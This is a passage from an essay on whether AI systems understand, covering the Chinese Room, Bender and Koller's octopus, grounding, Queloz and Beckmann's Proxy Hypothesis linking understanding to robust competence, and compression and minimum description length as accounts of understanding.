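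Within its hour, the imaginary machine isn't brittle, because the programmers have prepared a reply to everything that anyone could type. It fails only when the hour runs out or when someone asks about events that happened after the programmers finished. A person with unlimited time and memory could presumably carry on. Block accepts this difference, but points out that describing it requires talking about the person's memory and language mechanisms, which a purely behavioural definition was supposed to avoid. Any table small enough to build will run out much sooner, as LOOK-UP did at 2.5 seconds, and Jones is lost as soon as one of the grandmasters goes home. The kind of internal organization that Block's machine lacks therefore affects performance in cases that nobody has prepared for.

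### The octopus and the parrot

Searle and Block both allow that a system without understanding might never give itself away. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, predict that it will if it has learned only from text. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things that people use expressions to convey or achieve. In symbols,

M ⊆ E × I

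where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to convey the intent i. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns a window, which is not a piece of language. A system trained only on text sees the expressions and never the intents, so Bender and Koller argue that it has no way to learn how they pair up.

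In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. The octopus has no idea what a coconut is, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in reply to similar messages. A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A. She has only some sticks and urgently asks for help, but the octopus has nothing useful to offer. GPT-2, a language model of the time, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender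 and Koller gave it the bear question.

Current language models give detailed advice about both bears and catapults. One explanation is that they have read much more than two islanders' messages, including a lot about how ropes, sticks and animals behave. Bender and Koller argue that the amount of text doesn't matter, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. But this assumes that a system that doesn't learn meaning can only memorize, when it might instead learn regularities that carry over to messages it has never seen.

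Another explanation is that developers no longer train their models on text alone. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with something else, such as photographs. They even accept this for computer code with unit tests, which pair inputs with the outputs a program should produce, as long as the system can recognize them as tests. Leading models now learn from images, human ratings and the results of running code. The original argument doesn't apply to these models, so their success doesn't refute it.

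Bender and Koller also ask what would follow if a system learned to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, as accurately as systems trained on human translations. They answer that accurate translation would then not require understanding. The same reply could protect their argument from any success by an AI system. But each time it was used, understanding would have less to do with performance, until the octopus was in the same position as the man in the Chinese Room.

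In 2021 Bender and several co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots". *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) summarizes the charge as being that these models can write fluently by recombining linguistic forms, with no necessary connection to meaning. How serious this is depends on what they recombine. *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) points out that early programs only counted sequences of words, so they could not detect any similarity between "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs". Modern models represent words by their relations to other words, so they can extend a pattern to new ones. In Borchmann's view, a model that has mastered how "justice" relates to "law", "fairness" and thousands of other words can use it correctly, and whether this counts as human-like understanding is irrelevant. Nobody asks whether a calculator understands 1 + 2 either, but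 engineers can explain why a calculator will get an untried sum right, which they can rarely do for a language model's answer to an untried question.

### Does a system need the right history?

The demand for a link to the world is one of several views on which understanding depends partly on a system's history. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. It has never met a second Alex, who is so similar that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Some people will want to say that the system understands the first Alex but not the second. This makes its history part of what understanding requires, because its internal state would be the same whichever Alex it had met.

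For words, the history can run through other people. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, but people can refer to him because they learned the name from others, in a chain that goes back to those who knew him. Rhee describes two arguments that language models can join such chains. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that models learn from words that writers used to refer to things, not from bare strings of letters. Koch (2025) argues that a name produced by a model can inherit its reference from the writers' use of it. Rhee accepts that models may refer in this derivative way but denies that they understand. He also thinks the chain explains too little, because it doesn't show how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas.

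Critics answer that a system needs its own contact with the world, through senses and movement. They often cite Stevan Harnad's example of someone who tries to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that sensory data alone would not solve this problem. They imagine a network that learns to predict what comes next in millions of recordings, each made by an implant that records everything a person senses and does over a lifetime. The network would connect the word "apple" with the look, weight and crunch of apples. But it would still be learning from records of people's contact with the world, as a language model does. Connecting a word with an image also doesn't explain what makes the image about anything.

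Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for an internal state to be about something. First, the state must carry information about that thing because of a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected the state for carrying that information. The second condition is needed because a representation must be able to be wrong, and smoke can't be wrong about fire. For example, certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution kept them because they did. Detecting edges is therefore their function, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

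Coelho Mollo and Millière think some language models can meet both conditions without images or a body, particularly if developers have trained them on human feedback. When raters prefer true answers, training can favour internal states that track the facts, and so give those states the function of tracking them. Cojocariu (2026) agrees in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* that a model's states need this kind of connection to the world, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

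Coelho Mollo and Millière are careful not to claim that models with such states understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks why the result would matter if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that it determines what a state is supposed to track, and so what counts as a mistake.

We can't tell directly from a system's history how well it will perform. Two systems in the same internal state will respond alike to the same input, however they got there, so the AI therapist would do equally well with either Alex. History can still be useful evidence. Chen and colleagues mention model collapse, in which developers repeatedly train models on the output of other models and performance breaks down as the connection to the original data disappears. But they also note that artificial data can improve a system's performance, even though it weakens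 that connection.

### Does a system need experience?

David Bourget argues that grasping a claim, unlike merely believing it, is a matter of conscious experience. A person who has never seen colours may believe that ripe tomatoes are red without grasping it. On the rival view, grasping a claim means being able to draw the right conclusions from it. Supporters of that view can say that this person partly grasps the claim, because he or she can infer that a green tomato isn't ripe but can't pick out the ripe ones by looking.

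The experience of imagining something may also add to understanding. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. The comparison seems to deepen their understanding, perhaps in a way unavailable to beings without experience. But experience might be only a means to understanding. Perhaps understanding love consists of having an accurate internal model of it, and nobody can form that model without having loved. In that case, a system without experience might give worse advice about love. If it somehow acquired an equally good model from novels and letters, its advice would be just as good.

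Searle's 1980 Chinese Room argument concerns intentionality, though people often take it to be about consciousness. Nonzero, however, quotes a 2010 passage in which Searle says it concerned both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, those who reject the link he draws between the two can hold that a program might create understanding without consciousness.

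In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) defends a similar position using Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to be someone, while access consciousness means that information is available to many parts of a mind at once. Masley argues that human understanding mostly doesn't depend on either, and that where it does, it needs only aspects of access consciousness that current models can replicate. Access consciousness could plausibly affect performance, because a system that shares information widely can use in one task what it picked up in another. But if two systems process information identically and only one has experiences, knowing which one has them doesn't help predict which will succeed.

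### Competence without comprehension

Daniel Dennett argued that comprehension, where it exists, is built up out of simpler competences, whereas people tend to assume that comprehension comes first and produces competence. In his view, evolution produced a great deal of competence with no comprehension behind it. Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of one, and a computer adds correctly without knowing what arithmetic is. If Dennett is right, the man in the Chinese Room lacks further competences, such as recognizing a hamburger when the Chinese word for it comes up, rather than a special ingredient.

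The simpler kind of competence can be very reliable and still have limits that nobody would guess from watching it work. In a story that Dennett helped make famous, a digger wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to check the burrow. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres away while she is inside, she drags it back and checks again, and she may repeat this dozens of times. Real wasps are less rigid than the story suggests, and some soon give up the routine. The routine works because a paralysed cricket normally stays where the wasp leaves it. Training can likewise give a network a routine that works only while some unnoticed feature of the training data stays the same.

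### Which kinds of understanding could predict competence?

Intentionality in Searle's sense and phenomenal experience are poor proxies for robust competence, because a system could lack either one and perform just as well. The right causal history is at most indirect evidence of such competence. The two remaining candidates correspond to the two families of accounts. The first is a broad ability to explain, predict and solve problems. Evidence that a system has part of this ability is some reason to expect the rest, but a system with the whole ability is by definition robustly competent over that range. The second is internal organization of the kind that EQUATION has and Block's machine lacks. This candidate is more informative, because two systems with the same test score can differ in their internal organization, and the difference can affect what they do in untested cases.

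Recent defenders and sceptics disagree about both the answers to these questions and whether they are worth asking. Borchmann would drop the question of understanding and judge models by how well they have mastered the relations within text. Masley thinks the question matters because people who say that AI can't really think usually conclude that it will do badly on any unfamiliar problem that takes careful reasoning. He believes that current models do think and understand, and that people in 1960 would have said so at once if they could have tried one.

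Sceptics now rely less on thought experiments and more on models' uneven performance on altered problems. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell argues that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence" that doesn't work as human minds do, and that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. She proposes adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s who tapped out answers to arithmetic questions with his hoof and convinced many observers that he could calculate. When a psychologist tested him with questions whose answers the questioner didn't know, Hans nearly always got them wrong. He had been watching for small movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number.

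## Why ask about understanding instead of measuring performance?

The psychologist who exposed Clever Hans tested the horse's performance and didn't need a theory of what it is to understand arithmetic. Perhaps people who want to know how far they can rely on an AI model should likewise test it under more varied conditions, without asking whether it understands. Queloz and Beckmann think this would mean giving up a useful concept. According to their Proxy Hypothesis, the concept of understanding developed because it gives people a reliable and efficient way to find robust competence.

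### The Proxy Hypothesis

The argument starts from the division of labour. Nobody can fly their own plane, treat their own illnesses and repair their own car, so people constantly have to decide whom to trust and whom to learn from. For both, they need to find someone with robust competence. Queloz and Beckmann argue that the concept of understanding helps people decide whom to trust, which they call its fiduciary function, and whom to learn from, which they call its transmission function.

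Robust competence is hard to observe directly. Compiling someone's track record takes work, and the record usually covers few cases, most of them routine. An airline captain may have landed safely thousands of times without ever having an engine fail, so those landings are weak evidence of how she would handle an engine failure.

A brittle ability can also look exactly like a robust one. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) gives an example from a visual puzzle, in which coloured shapes overlap on a grid and the task is to find the one at the bottom of the pile. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, looked for the colour with the lowest density, which is the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest box that contains them. This often works, because a shape that lies under others has cells missing. It gave the right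 answer, and would have done so on the puzzle's other test grids too. But suppose that a hollow 5 × 5 frame lies on top of one corner of a solid 5 × 5 square and hides four of its cells. The densities are then

frame: 16 / 25 = 0.64

square: 21 / 25 = 0.84

and the rule picks the frame, although it is on top. More grids of the original kind would not have revealed the problem.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that understanding is quicker to check than a track record. It takes only a few minutes to ask someone to explain a principle, answer a what-if question or work through a difficult case. The answers also provide evidence about cases the track record doesn't cover. Queloz and Beckmann take understanding to be an internal model of how the parts of a subject depend on one another, and such a model can apply to situations the person has never met. Two people with identical records may differ in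 whether they have such a model, so it makes sense to ask about understanding as well as looking at the record.

### Five signs of understanding

Nobody can see another person's internal model, so people look for signs of it. Queloz and Beckmann list principled explanation, accurate prediction, success on hard cases, the handling of counterfactuals and patterned error. A mechanic who understands why engines overheat might show them as follows:

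- She can explain the principle briefly and without incidental detail: anything that blocks the coolant, or the air passing through the radiator, can cause overheating.
- She makes accurate predictions about cars she hasn't seen before, such as whether one with a small leak will get over a mountain pass.
- She can solve hard cases, like a car that overheats only in traffic jams. She suspects the fan, because a moving car gets enough air through its radiator without one.
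- She can handle counterfactuals, or what-if questions. If the thermostat had stuck open rather than shut, the engine would have been slow to warm up.
- Her errors form a pattern. If she learned on petrol cars, she may misjudge electric ones in ways that a colleague could anticipate, while her work on petrol cars stays sound.

Any one of these can mislead. She might have memorized the explanation from a manual, or seen the car with the broken fan before. Queloz and Beckmann claim that humans, at least, find it difficult to show all five consistently without understanding. This may not be as difficult for an AI system.

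Patterned error seems the weakest of the five on its own, because shortcuts also produce patterns. The density rule fails predictably when a sparse shape lies on top of a solid one. The errors also need to follow from a sensible simplification of the subject. EQUATION, the program that ignores air resistance, always overestimates how far an object will fall, and by more for a feather than for a steel ball. Someone who knows what the formula leaves out can tell when to stop trusting it.

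### Competence that comes from elsewhere

Queloz and Beckmann call robust competence "polygenic", meaning that it can have different grounds. Achilles, with his strength and reflexes, is at one extreme, and Johannes Kepler is at the other. Kepler found the laws of planetary motion in another astronomer's records, and he could predict where the planets would be almost entirely because he had grasped the shape of their orbits. People have a separate word for each kind of ground, such as strength, skill, virtue or understanding, and use the one that fits the task. For example, they look for strength in someone who will move a piano and understanding in someone who will make a diagnosis.

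Understanding is therefore not necessary for robust competence. Achilles could give a muddled account of how to fight with a spear and still fight well. Understanding is not always sufficient either. A surgeon who has developed a tremor may understand an operation as well as ever but no longer be able to perform it. To use understanding as a proxy for competence, people need some reason to think that success at the task depends mainly on understanding. They have plenty of experience with human doctors on which to base that judgment. With a new kind of system, they may still be trying to find out what its competence depends on.

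### Is competence all that matters?

Some philosophers would leave out the proxy and care only about competence. Robert Brandom compares a person who reports that it is cold with a thermostat and a parrot. All three may respond reliably to the temperature, but only the person has the concept of cold. Brandom, following Wilfrid Sellars, holds that having a concept is practical mastery of the inferences that involve it. For instance, the person can conclude that the pond may freeze, or withdraw the report on learning that the thermometer is broken. On this view, a student of mathematics should practise the moves until they have mastered them, rather than wait for an "inner light" to go on.

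Philipp Koralus, as quoted by Queloz and Beckmann, holds that competence is "what is worth caring about in the notion of understanding." He recommends focusing on competence from now on when studying both human reason and artificial intelligence.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that if understanding were the same thing as competence, it could not explain why some people's competence lasts when conditions change. Brandom can still distinguish a student who has mastered a subject from one who has memorized the old exam papers, because mastery of a concept's inferences covers far more than anyone's track record. He can also recommend the same what-if questions as a way of sampling that mastery. He and Queloz and Beckmann disagree about whether the answers are evidence of something further that produces them.

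Koralus's advice works best where competence is easy to measure. A chess program can play thousands of games against strong opponents, and if it keeps winning, we can expect it to win the next one without knowing whether it understands chess. Testing an AI model on ten thousand medical questions is also far easier than watching a doctor treat ten thousand patients. This weakens the part of the Proxy Hypothesis that concerns labour. The other part remains, because even a large test can leave out the kind of case that matters, and the testers may not know which kind that is.

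### Experts and explainers

Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, thinks the concept has a different job, which is to pick out good explainers. Using a method he calls function-first epistemology, he starts with a plausible guess about what a concept does for people, given their needs and limitations. He then works out what a concept with that job would be like and compares the result with how people use the word. He borrows this approach from Edward Craig, who argued that people speak of knowledge to recommend good sources of information. Someone asking the way to Yankee Stadium needs only a reliable informant, but someone asking why the climate is changing needs a person who can explain it.

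An obvious counterexample is a presidential candidate who knows little about the climate but memorizes a correct paragraph on greenhouse gases for his speeches. Hannon answers that giving one explanation doesn't make the candidate a good explainer. Good explainers can usually tell correct explanations from incorrect ones, put explanations in their own words, elaborate on them and answer related questions. Hannon also considers Barney, who saw how milk got onto the floor but can't speak or write. In Hannon's view, Barney understands why the milk is there as long as he can explain it to himself.

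With these additions, Hannon's good explainers can do much of what Queloz and Beckmann look for, so the same people will usually count as understanding on both views. The views differ on a chess grandmaster who sees at once that a position is strong but can't say why. Queloz and Beckmann credit the grandmaster with a tacit internal model. Hannon's account covers only understanding why something is the case, and he treats skills that people can't explain as a different kind of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann's concept would be better for choosing a player for a team, though Hannon's seems better for choosing a coach.

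Queloz and Beckmann accept that people who understand a subject can be terrible at teaching it. They value explanation as one way to detect competence and the main way to pass it on. But if good performers often taught badly, finding someone to trust and finding someone to learn from would overlap less than their hypothesis suggests.

Experiments by David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson suggest that the best performers do not always give the best advice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice* describes a game in which players have a minute to make as many words as possible from a board of letters. More than 1,100 people played it and said whose advice they would like, and they strongly preferred the best players. The researchers then had 100 other players write advice, and gave some of it to a randomly chosen part of another group of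 2,085 people. The advice helped, but advice from the best players helped no more on average than advice from the rest. A study with darts had a similar result. The best players wrote more suggestions, and readers mistook this for quality.

These studies measured performance, not understanding, and someone may find words quickly without knowing how they do it. So the results are compatible with the Proxy Hypothesis, and give some support to the idea that people need more than a track record to choose a teacher. But they also suggest that people are poor judges of explanations, since readers who knew nothing about the advisers were impressed by the amount of advice. The researchers caution, in a passage quoted in the magazine The Psychologist, that performance can still sometimes be a useful guide to the quality of advice.

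### When people say that someone understands

If the Proxy Hypothesis is right, people should be more willing to rely on those they think understand a subject. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2015) tested this in four online experiments, reported in *Depth and deference*. Participants read short stories and rated statements on a seven-point scale.

In the first, most participants read one of two stories about Richard, who has learned some facts about the planet Mercury and general relativity. In one story, he has never connected the two subjects. In the other, someone has told him that general relativity explains certain oddities in Mercury's orbit, but he can't answer any further questions about it. Participants who read the first story gave Richard little credit for knowing or understanding why the orbit is odd. Those who read the second were more willing to say that he knew why than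 that he understood why.

In the second experiment, participants rated a student, Edward, on his knowledge and his understanding of why the dinosaurs died out. On Monday he has no idea. On Tuesday he learns that an asteroid was responsible, but not how. He then learns that debris from the impact blocked the sunlight and stopped plants from growing, and finally he learns enough to explain why other asteroids did not have the same effect. Both ratings rose with each lesson, and after every lesson participants rated his knowledge higher than his understanding.

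For the third and fourth experiments, Wilkenfeld and colleagues wrote stories about eight people who each press some keys by accident and make an X appear on a computer screen. The least informed has no idea why it appeared, and the best informed has learned more about the machine than anyone else, down to the physics. Participants rated how far each person knew and understood why the X had appeared, and how useful that person would be for various purposes. The researchers then calculated how closely each participant's ratings rose and fell together. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

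| Purpose | Correlation with "knows why" | Correlation with "understands why" |
|---|---|---|
| Saying on a game show how to make an X appear (third experiment) | 0.865 | 0.864 |
| Helping someone with a technical problem on a computer (third) | 0.678 | 0.735 |
| Solving a problem with the computer themselves (fourth) | 0.619 | 0.726 |
| Advising someone on how to solve it (fourth) | 0.619 | 0.716 |

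Both words were equally good guides to whom participants would consult for the single fact about the X, but "understands" was the better guide for other computer problems. The third experiment also asked whether each of the eight people would be a good source of help with a difficult economics problem. Most participants gave the same answer for all eight, so they were not simply treating the better-informed people as cleverer in general.

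This is roughly what the Proxy Hypothesis predicts. People require more depth before they say that someone understands, and they then expect that person to be good at related problems. Understanding was also linked to solving a problem as closely as to giving advice about it, which fits Queloz and Beckmann's view slightly better than Hannon's. This is only weak evidence, though, because the better-informed characters would plausibly be better at both.

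Wilkenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation between the two judgments doesn't show that the purpose of one is to guide the other. The participants also had an easier task than people do in real life, because the stories told them exactly what each character knew. And because the characters were fictional, nobody could check whether the ones participants trusted would have fixed the computer.

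### Does the argument work?

Explaining what a concept is for doesn't show that the concept serves that purpose. Employers have used handwriting to judge applicants' characters. They had a real need and the method was cheap, but handwriting is a poor guide to character. Judgments about understanding could likewise be a poor guide to competence. Hannon allows for this possibility when he says his method lets philosophers assess how well people's practices meet their needs.

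The long use of the concept of understanding is some evidence in its favour. If mechanics who could explain engines were no better at repairing them, customers would have had many chances to notice. But such feedback depends on failures being frequent and visible. It is also feedback about people, and a proxy that works well for them may not work for something that learns differently. Even with people, it is unwise to settle the matter by asking them whether they understand. Hannon cites psychological research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something until they have to explain it.

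Understanding can be a proxy for competence without circularity, even though tests of understanding, such as predicting accurately, solving hard cases and answering what-if questions, seem to measure competence themselves. It would be circular to say that the mechanic will cope with new cars because she understands engines if the only evidence that she understands them were that she copes with new cars. But a test can use one kind of performance to predict another. A doctor can learn more from a treadmill test than how well the patient walks on a treadmill, because the doctor knows how the heart works.

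In the same way, a hypothesis about what someone understands suggests which questions to ask. A tester who wonders whether a system grasps what it means for one shape to lie on top of another will soon think to try a hollow frame. Koralus could reply that this is just good test design, and for many purposes he would be right. The difference between asking about understanding and measuring performance well is smaller than it appears. It matters most when the evidence comes from something other than performance on the task, such as an explanation or, for a machine, its internal workings.

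To earn its place beside a track record, evidence of understanding has to change what one should expect from people whose records are the same. Suppose that half of the doctors with perfect records on routine cases are robustly competent and the other half are brittle. More routine cases won't separate them, because both groups get them right. Now suppose that a certain what-if question gets a correct answer from 90% of the robust doctors and 30% of the brittle ones. The probability that a doctor who answers correctly is robust is

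(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

and for a doctor who answers incorrectly it is 0.125. A second question of the same quality, if the answers are independent within each group, raises the 0.75 to 0.9. One or two minutes of conversation would then be worth more than another hundred routine cases.

The result depends heavily on the 30%. If the question became well known and brittle doctors memorized the answer, they too might get it right 90% of the time. A correct answer would then leave the probability at its starting value of 0.5, even if the doctor seemed to understand very well.

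## Why would understanding produce competence that lasts in new cases?

A what-if question can separate robust doctors from brittle ones only if understanding helps people succeed in new cases. Queloz and Beckmann think it does, because understanding allows prediction. Someone with an internal model of a subject can work out what will happen without having memorized it, so they need to memorize less and aren't limited to the cases they remember.

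They give the example of an hourly weather report, R for rain or D for dry, which takes 24 letters a day. If the sender discovers that a cold front always brings six hours of rain, the sender need only report when the rain started and any exceptions to the rule. The sender can also use the rule to predict the rain from tomorrow's front.

The two programs for falling objects differ in the same way. LOOK-UP needs another entry for every new case, while EQUATION can use the formula it already has. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald considers a table of heights and the times objects took to fall from them. One can shorten the table by writing down the formula, the heights, and the small differences between the measured and predicted times.

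### Counting the bits

Information theory makes the connection between prediction and storage exact. A bit is a single 0 or 1. It takes log₂ M bits to pick out one of M equally likely options, so one of eight takes three bits. If some outcomes are likelier than others, a good code gives them shorter descriptions. The ideal length for an outcome is its surprisal,

surprisal = −log₂ P

where P is the probability that the model gave to the outcome. If P is 1, the surprisal is 0 bits, because nobody needs to be told about something that was certain to happen. If P is 1/2 the surprisal is 1 bit, and if P is 1/1024 it is 10 bits.

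A model M compresses the data D if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

Here L stands for length in bits. L(D) is the number of bits needed to store the data as they are, and L(M) is the number needed to write down the model. L(D|M) is the number needed to specify everything about the data that the model does not determine, which is the sum of the surprisals of the individual observations.

Suppose a machine prints 100 letters, each A or B. They alternate, starting with A, except that the wrong letter appears in four places. Storing the letters one by one costs 100 bits. Storing them with the help of the rule costs much less:

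- The rule "alternate, starting with A" costs, say, 10 bits.
- The number of exceptions could be anything from 0 to 100. That makes 101 possibilities, and log₂ 101 is about 7 bits.
- There are 3,921,225 ways to choose four places out of 100, so it takes about 22 bits to say where the exceptions are.

The total is about 39 bits. The 10 bits for the rule are an assumption, because a rule's length depends on the language used to write it. Grünwald warns that the choice of language can matter a lot for small samples. Here, the rule would have to be 71 bits long before the saving disappeared.

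A memorized table of the letters takes the full 100 bits and has no entry for letter 101, whereas the rule predicts an A. There is good reason to think the pattern is real, because random data can almost never be shortened this much. Grünwald shows that a code chosen in advance can shorten at most one in 2ᵏ random sequences by more than k bits. The rule saves 61 bits. If the letters came from fair coin tosses, the chance of saving more than 60 would be less than one in a billion billion.

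### From Brahe to Newton

Queloz and Beckmann's main example comes from astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets with unprecedented precision, but a catalogue of past positions doesn't contain future ones. Kepler's three laws, which he drew from these records, are that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that planets further from the Sun take longer to go round it. The third law has an exact form,

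T² = a³

where T is the length of the planet's orbit in years and a is its average distance from the Sun, measured in multiples of the Earth's distance. With these laws, a few numbers for each planet could replace pages of positions.

The laws also worked for planets that Kepler had never heard of. William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, more than 150 years after Kepler published the third law. Uranus is about 19.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth, so one orbit should take √(19.2³), or about 84 years, and it does.

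Kepler couldn't explain why the planets followed his laws. Isaac Newton derived Kepler's laws from his own laws of motion and gravitation, which also apply to moons, comets, tides and falling objects. Newton's laws can therefore shorten the description of a dataset that includes all of these, most of which would have to be stored separately if we had only Kepler's laws. Newton's theory also explained small departures from Kepler's laws as the result of the planets pulling on one another. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers used the theory to work out where an unknown planet might be, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to that position.

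### Why an accurate model may be opaque

A more complicated model can often fit the data better, so anyone forming a model has to decide how much simplicity is worth. Queloz and Beckmann represent this with a weight, λ. The best model is the one with the lowest value of

L(D|M) + λL(M)

With λ = 1, this is the minimum description length principle that Grünwald explains. Suppose someone looking at the 100 letters finds a 30-bit rule that accounts for two of the four exceptions. The other two then cost about 19 bits, 7 for their number and 12 for their places. Which description is best depends on λ:

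| λ | Simple rule | Complicated rule | Memorized table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 49 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 33 | 31 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 22 | 10 |

If complexity is barely penalized, memorizing the data scores best. A higher λ protects against this, though it may also rule out a complicated pattern that is real. More data can help reveal such a pattern. If the complicated rule kept accounting for half of the exceptions, then over 1,000 letters with 40 exceptions it would save about 100 bits, while its extra complexity adds only 20. Grünwald therefore describes the preference for simple models as a strategy for small samples, and says it doesn't assume that the world is simple.

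People have further reasons to prefer simple models. They have limited memories, and they need to show others what they understand and to teach it. Queloz and Beckmann argue that these social needs push human understanding towards a few principles that fit into a conversation or a lesson. A neural network trained only for accurate prediction is under no such pressure. It may develop what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to state or teach. They contrast it with three other forms:

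| Form of understanding | Model | Predictions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nascent | Complex | Weak | Brahe's records |
| Schematic | Simple | Weak | A historian's account of why a war broke out |
| Opaque | Complex | Strong | Many neural networks and large climate models |
| Elegant | Simple | Strong | Newton's laws |

Freeborn gives a small example of how a network can be accurate without finding the simple description. He trained a network with 697 adjustable numbers on points from a curved surface with a central peak, a crater and regular ripples. A one-line formula describes the surface exactly, but the network approximated it with many flat pieces joined at the edges. This approximation can be very accurate within the region the training points came from. Far outside that region, the surface keeps rippling, but a network of this kind can only continue in flat sheets.

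Opaque understanding need not be brittle, since a complicated model may capture dependences that no simple one does. But its limits are harder to see. Anyone who reads EQUATION's formula can notice that it has no term for air. Freeborn's network cannot be read this way, so its users would have to test it to find out where it stops working.

### Language models as compressors

Training a language model to predict text also trains it to compress text. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, demonstrate this with arithmetic coding. This method starts with the range from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next symbol a share of the range in proportion to its predicted probability. It keeps the share that belongs to the actual symbol, divides that share in the same way for the next symbol, and so on. At the end, it stores a number from the final range. The better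 the model predicted the text, the wider this range is, and the fewer digits it takes to specify a number inside it. Someone with the same model can reverse the steps and recover the text exactly.

The number of digits depends on the total surprisal of the text, which is also what developers minimize when they train a language model. Ilya Sutskever, who helped develop some of the best-known models, concludes that a model that compresses well enough must come to understand the world the text describes. He gives the example of a detective story that breaks off just before the culprit's name. Guessing "the butler" will sometimes work, but predicting the name reliably requires some grasp of who lied and who had a motive.

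It is less clear whether language models satisfy the inequality, because it also counts the size of the model. Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, and it compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size. But at two bytes per weight the model takes up 140 gigabytes, so the model and compressed text together were about 140 times the size of the original. Such a model reduces the total size only if it is used to compress terabytes of data. Counting every weight at full size may also overstate L(M). According to *Requential Coding* (2026), weak methods of compressing networks make larger ones look more complex, although a larger network can have a shorter description and generalize better.

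### Is compression the same as understanding?

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin equates understanding with compression, writing that "comprehension is compression". Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, defends a version of this view for people. He argues that one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. He recalls a fellow student who memorized a logic proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step, whereas a logician remembers the outline and the method and can rebuild the rest. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) extends this account to AI systems.

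Zhang and Liu (2025), in *A Theory of Machine Understanding via the Minimum Description Length Principle*, argue that networks trained only to reduce prediction error don't understand what they learn. They propose a network that represents each input by a combination of active units. They argue that the shortest description of the data uses as few different combinations as possible, and that each combination then has to stand for one recognizable class of things. The paper is purely theoretical, so it is not yet known whether such a network would learn useful classes from real data.

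For Queloz and Beckmann, compression is a by-product of understanding. To understand the planets is to have a model of how they move, and a shorter description of Brahe's records is one of the things that this model makes possible. (*Compressing Graphs* combines the two ideas by treating what a person understands as a network of connections that can itself be compressed.)

Wilkenfeld concedes a point that counts against the identity claim. He considers 22 data points that follow a simple curve with some random error. A more complicated curve can pass closer to the points, and recording it may take less space than recording the simple curve plus the 22 errors. He accepts that the complicated curve then gives more understanding of "these data and no other", while the simple one gives a better sense of the wider world. But understanding only these data does not help predict a twenty-third point,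 so to connect understanding with new cases, he has to add that we want information about those cases.

A zip file also seems to show compression without understanding, since the program that makes it works without any knowledge of what the text is about. But the program tracks which strings recur and which symbols are common, and this amounts to making weak predictions about what comes next. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, a program of this kind, to continue pictures from the left half of each row of pixels, and the results were mostly noise. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that gzip is sensitive to real patterns in strings of symbols, but not to patterns in the things the symbols describe.

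They make a similar point about a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. The shorthand makes the book shorter and would work on other books with the same notation, but it can't predict where Venus will be next month. Kepler and the stenographer compressed the same records using different structures, and the kind of new case a compression helps with depends on which structure it uses. This also applies to a language model that compresses medical textbooks, because it might have learned how diseases work or only how doctors write.

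The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave an example from logic. One can define all the usual connectives, such as "and", "or" and "if", with a single symbol called the Sheffer stroke. A ↑ B means "not both A and B". A system with one connective looks simpler than a system with five, yet almost everyone finds it harder to understand. Queloz and Beckmann reply that it saves on L(M) and loses more on L(D|M), because ordinary statements become longer. "A or B" turns into

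(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)

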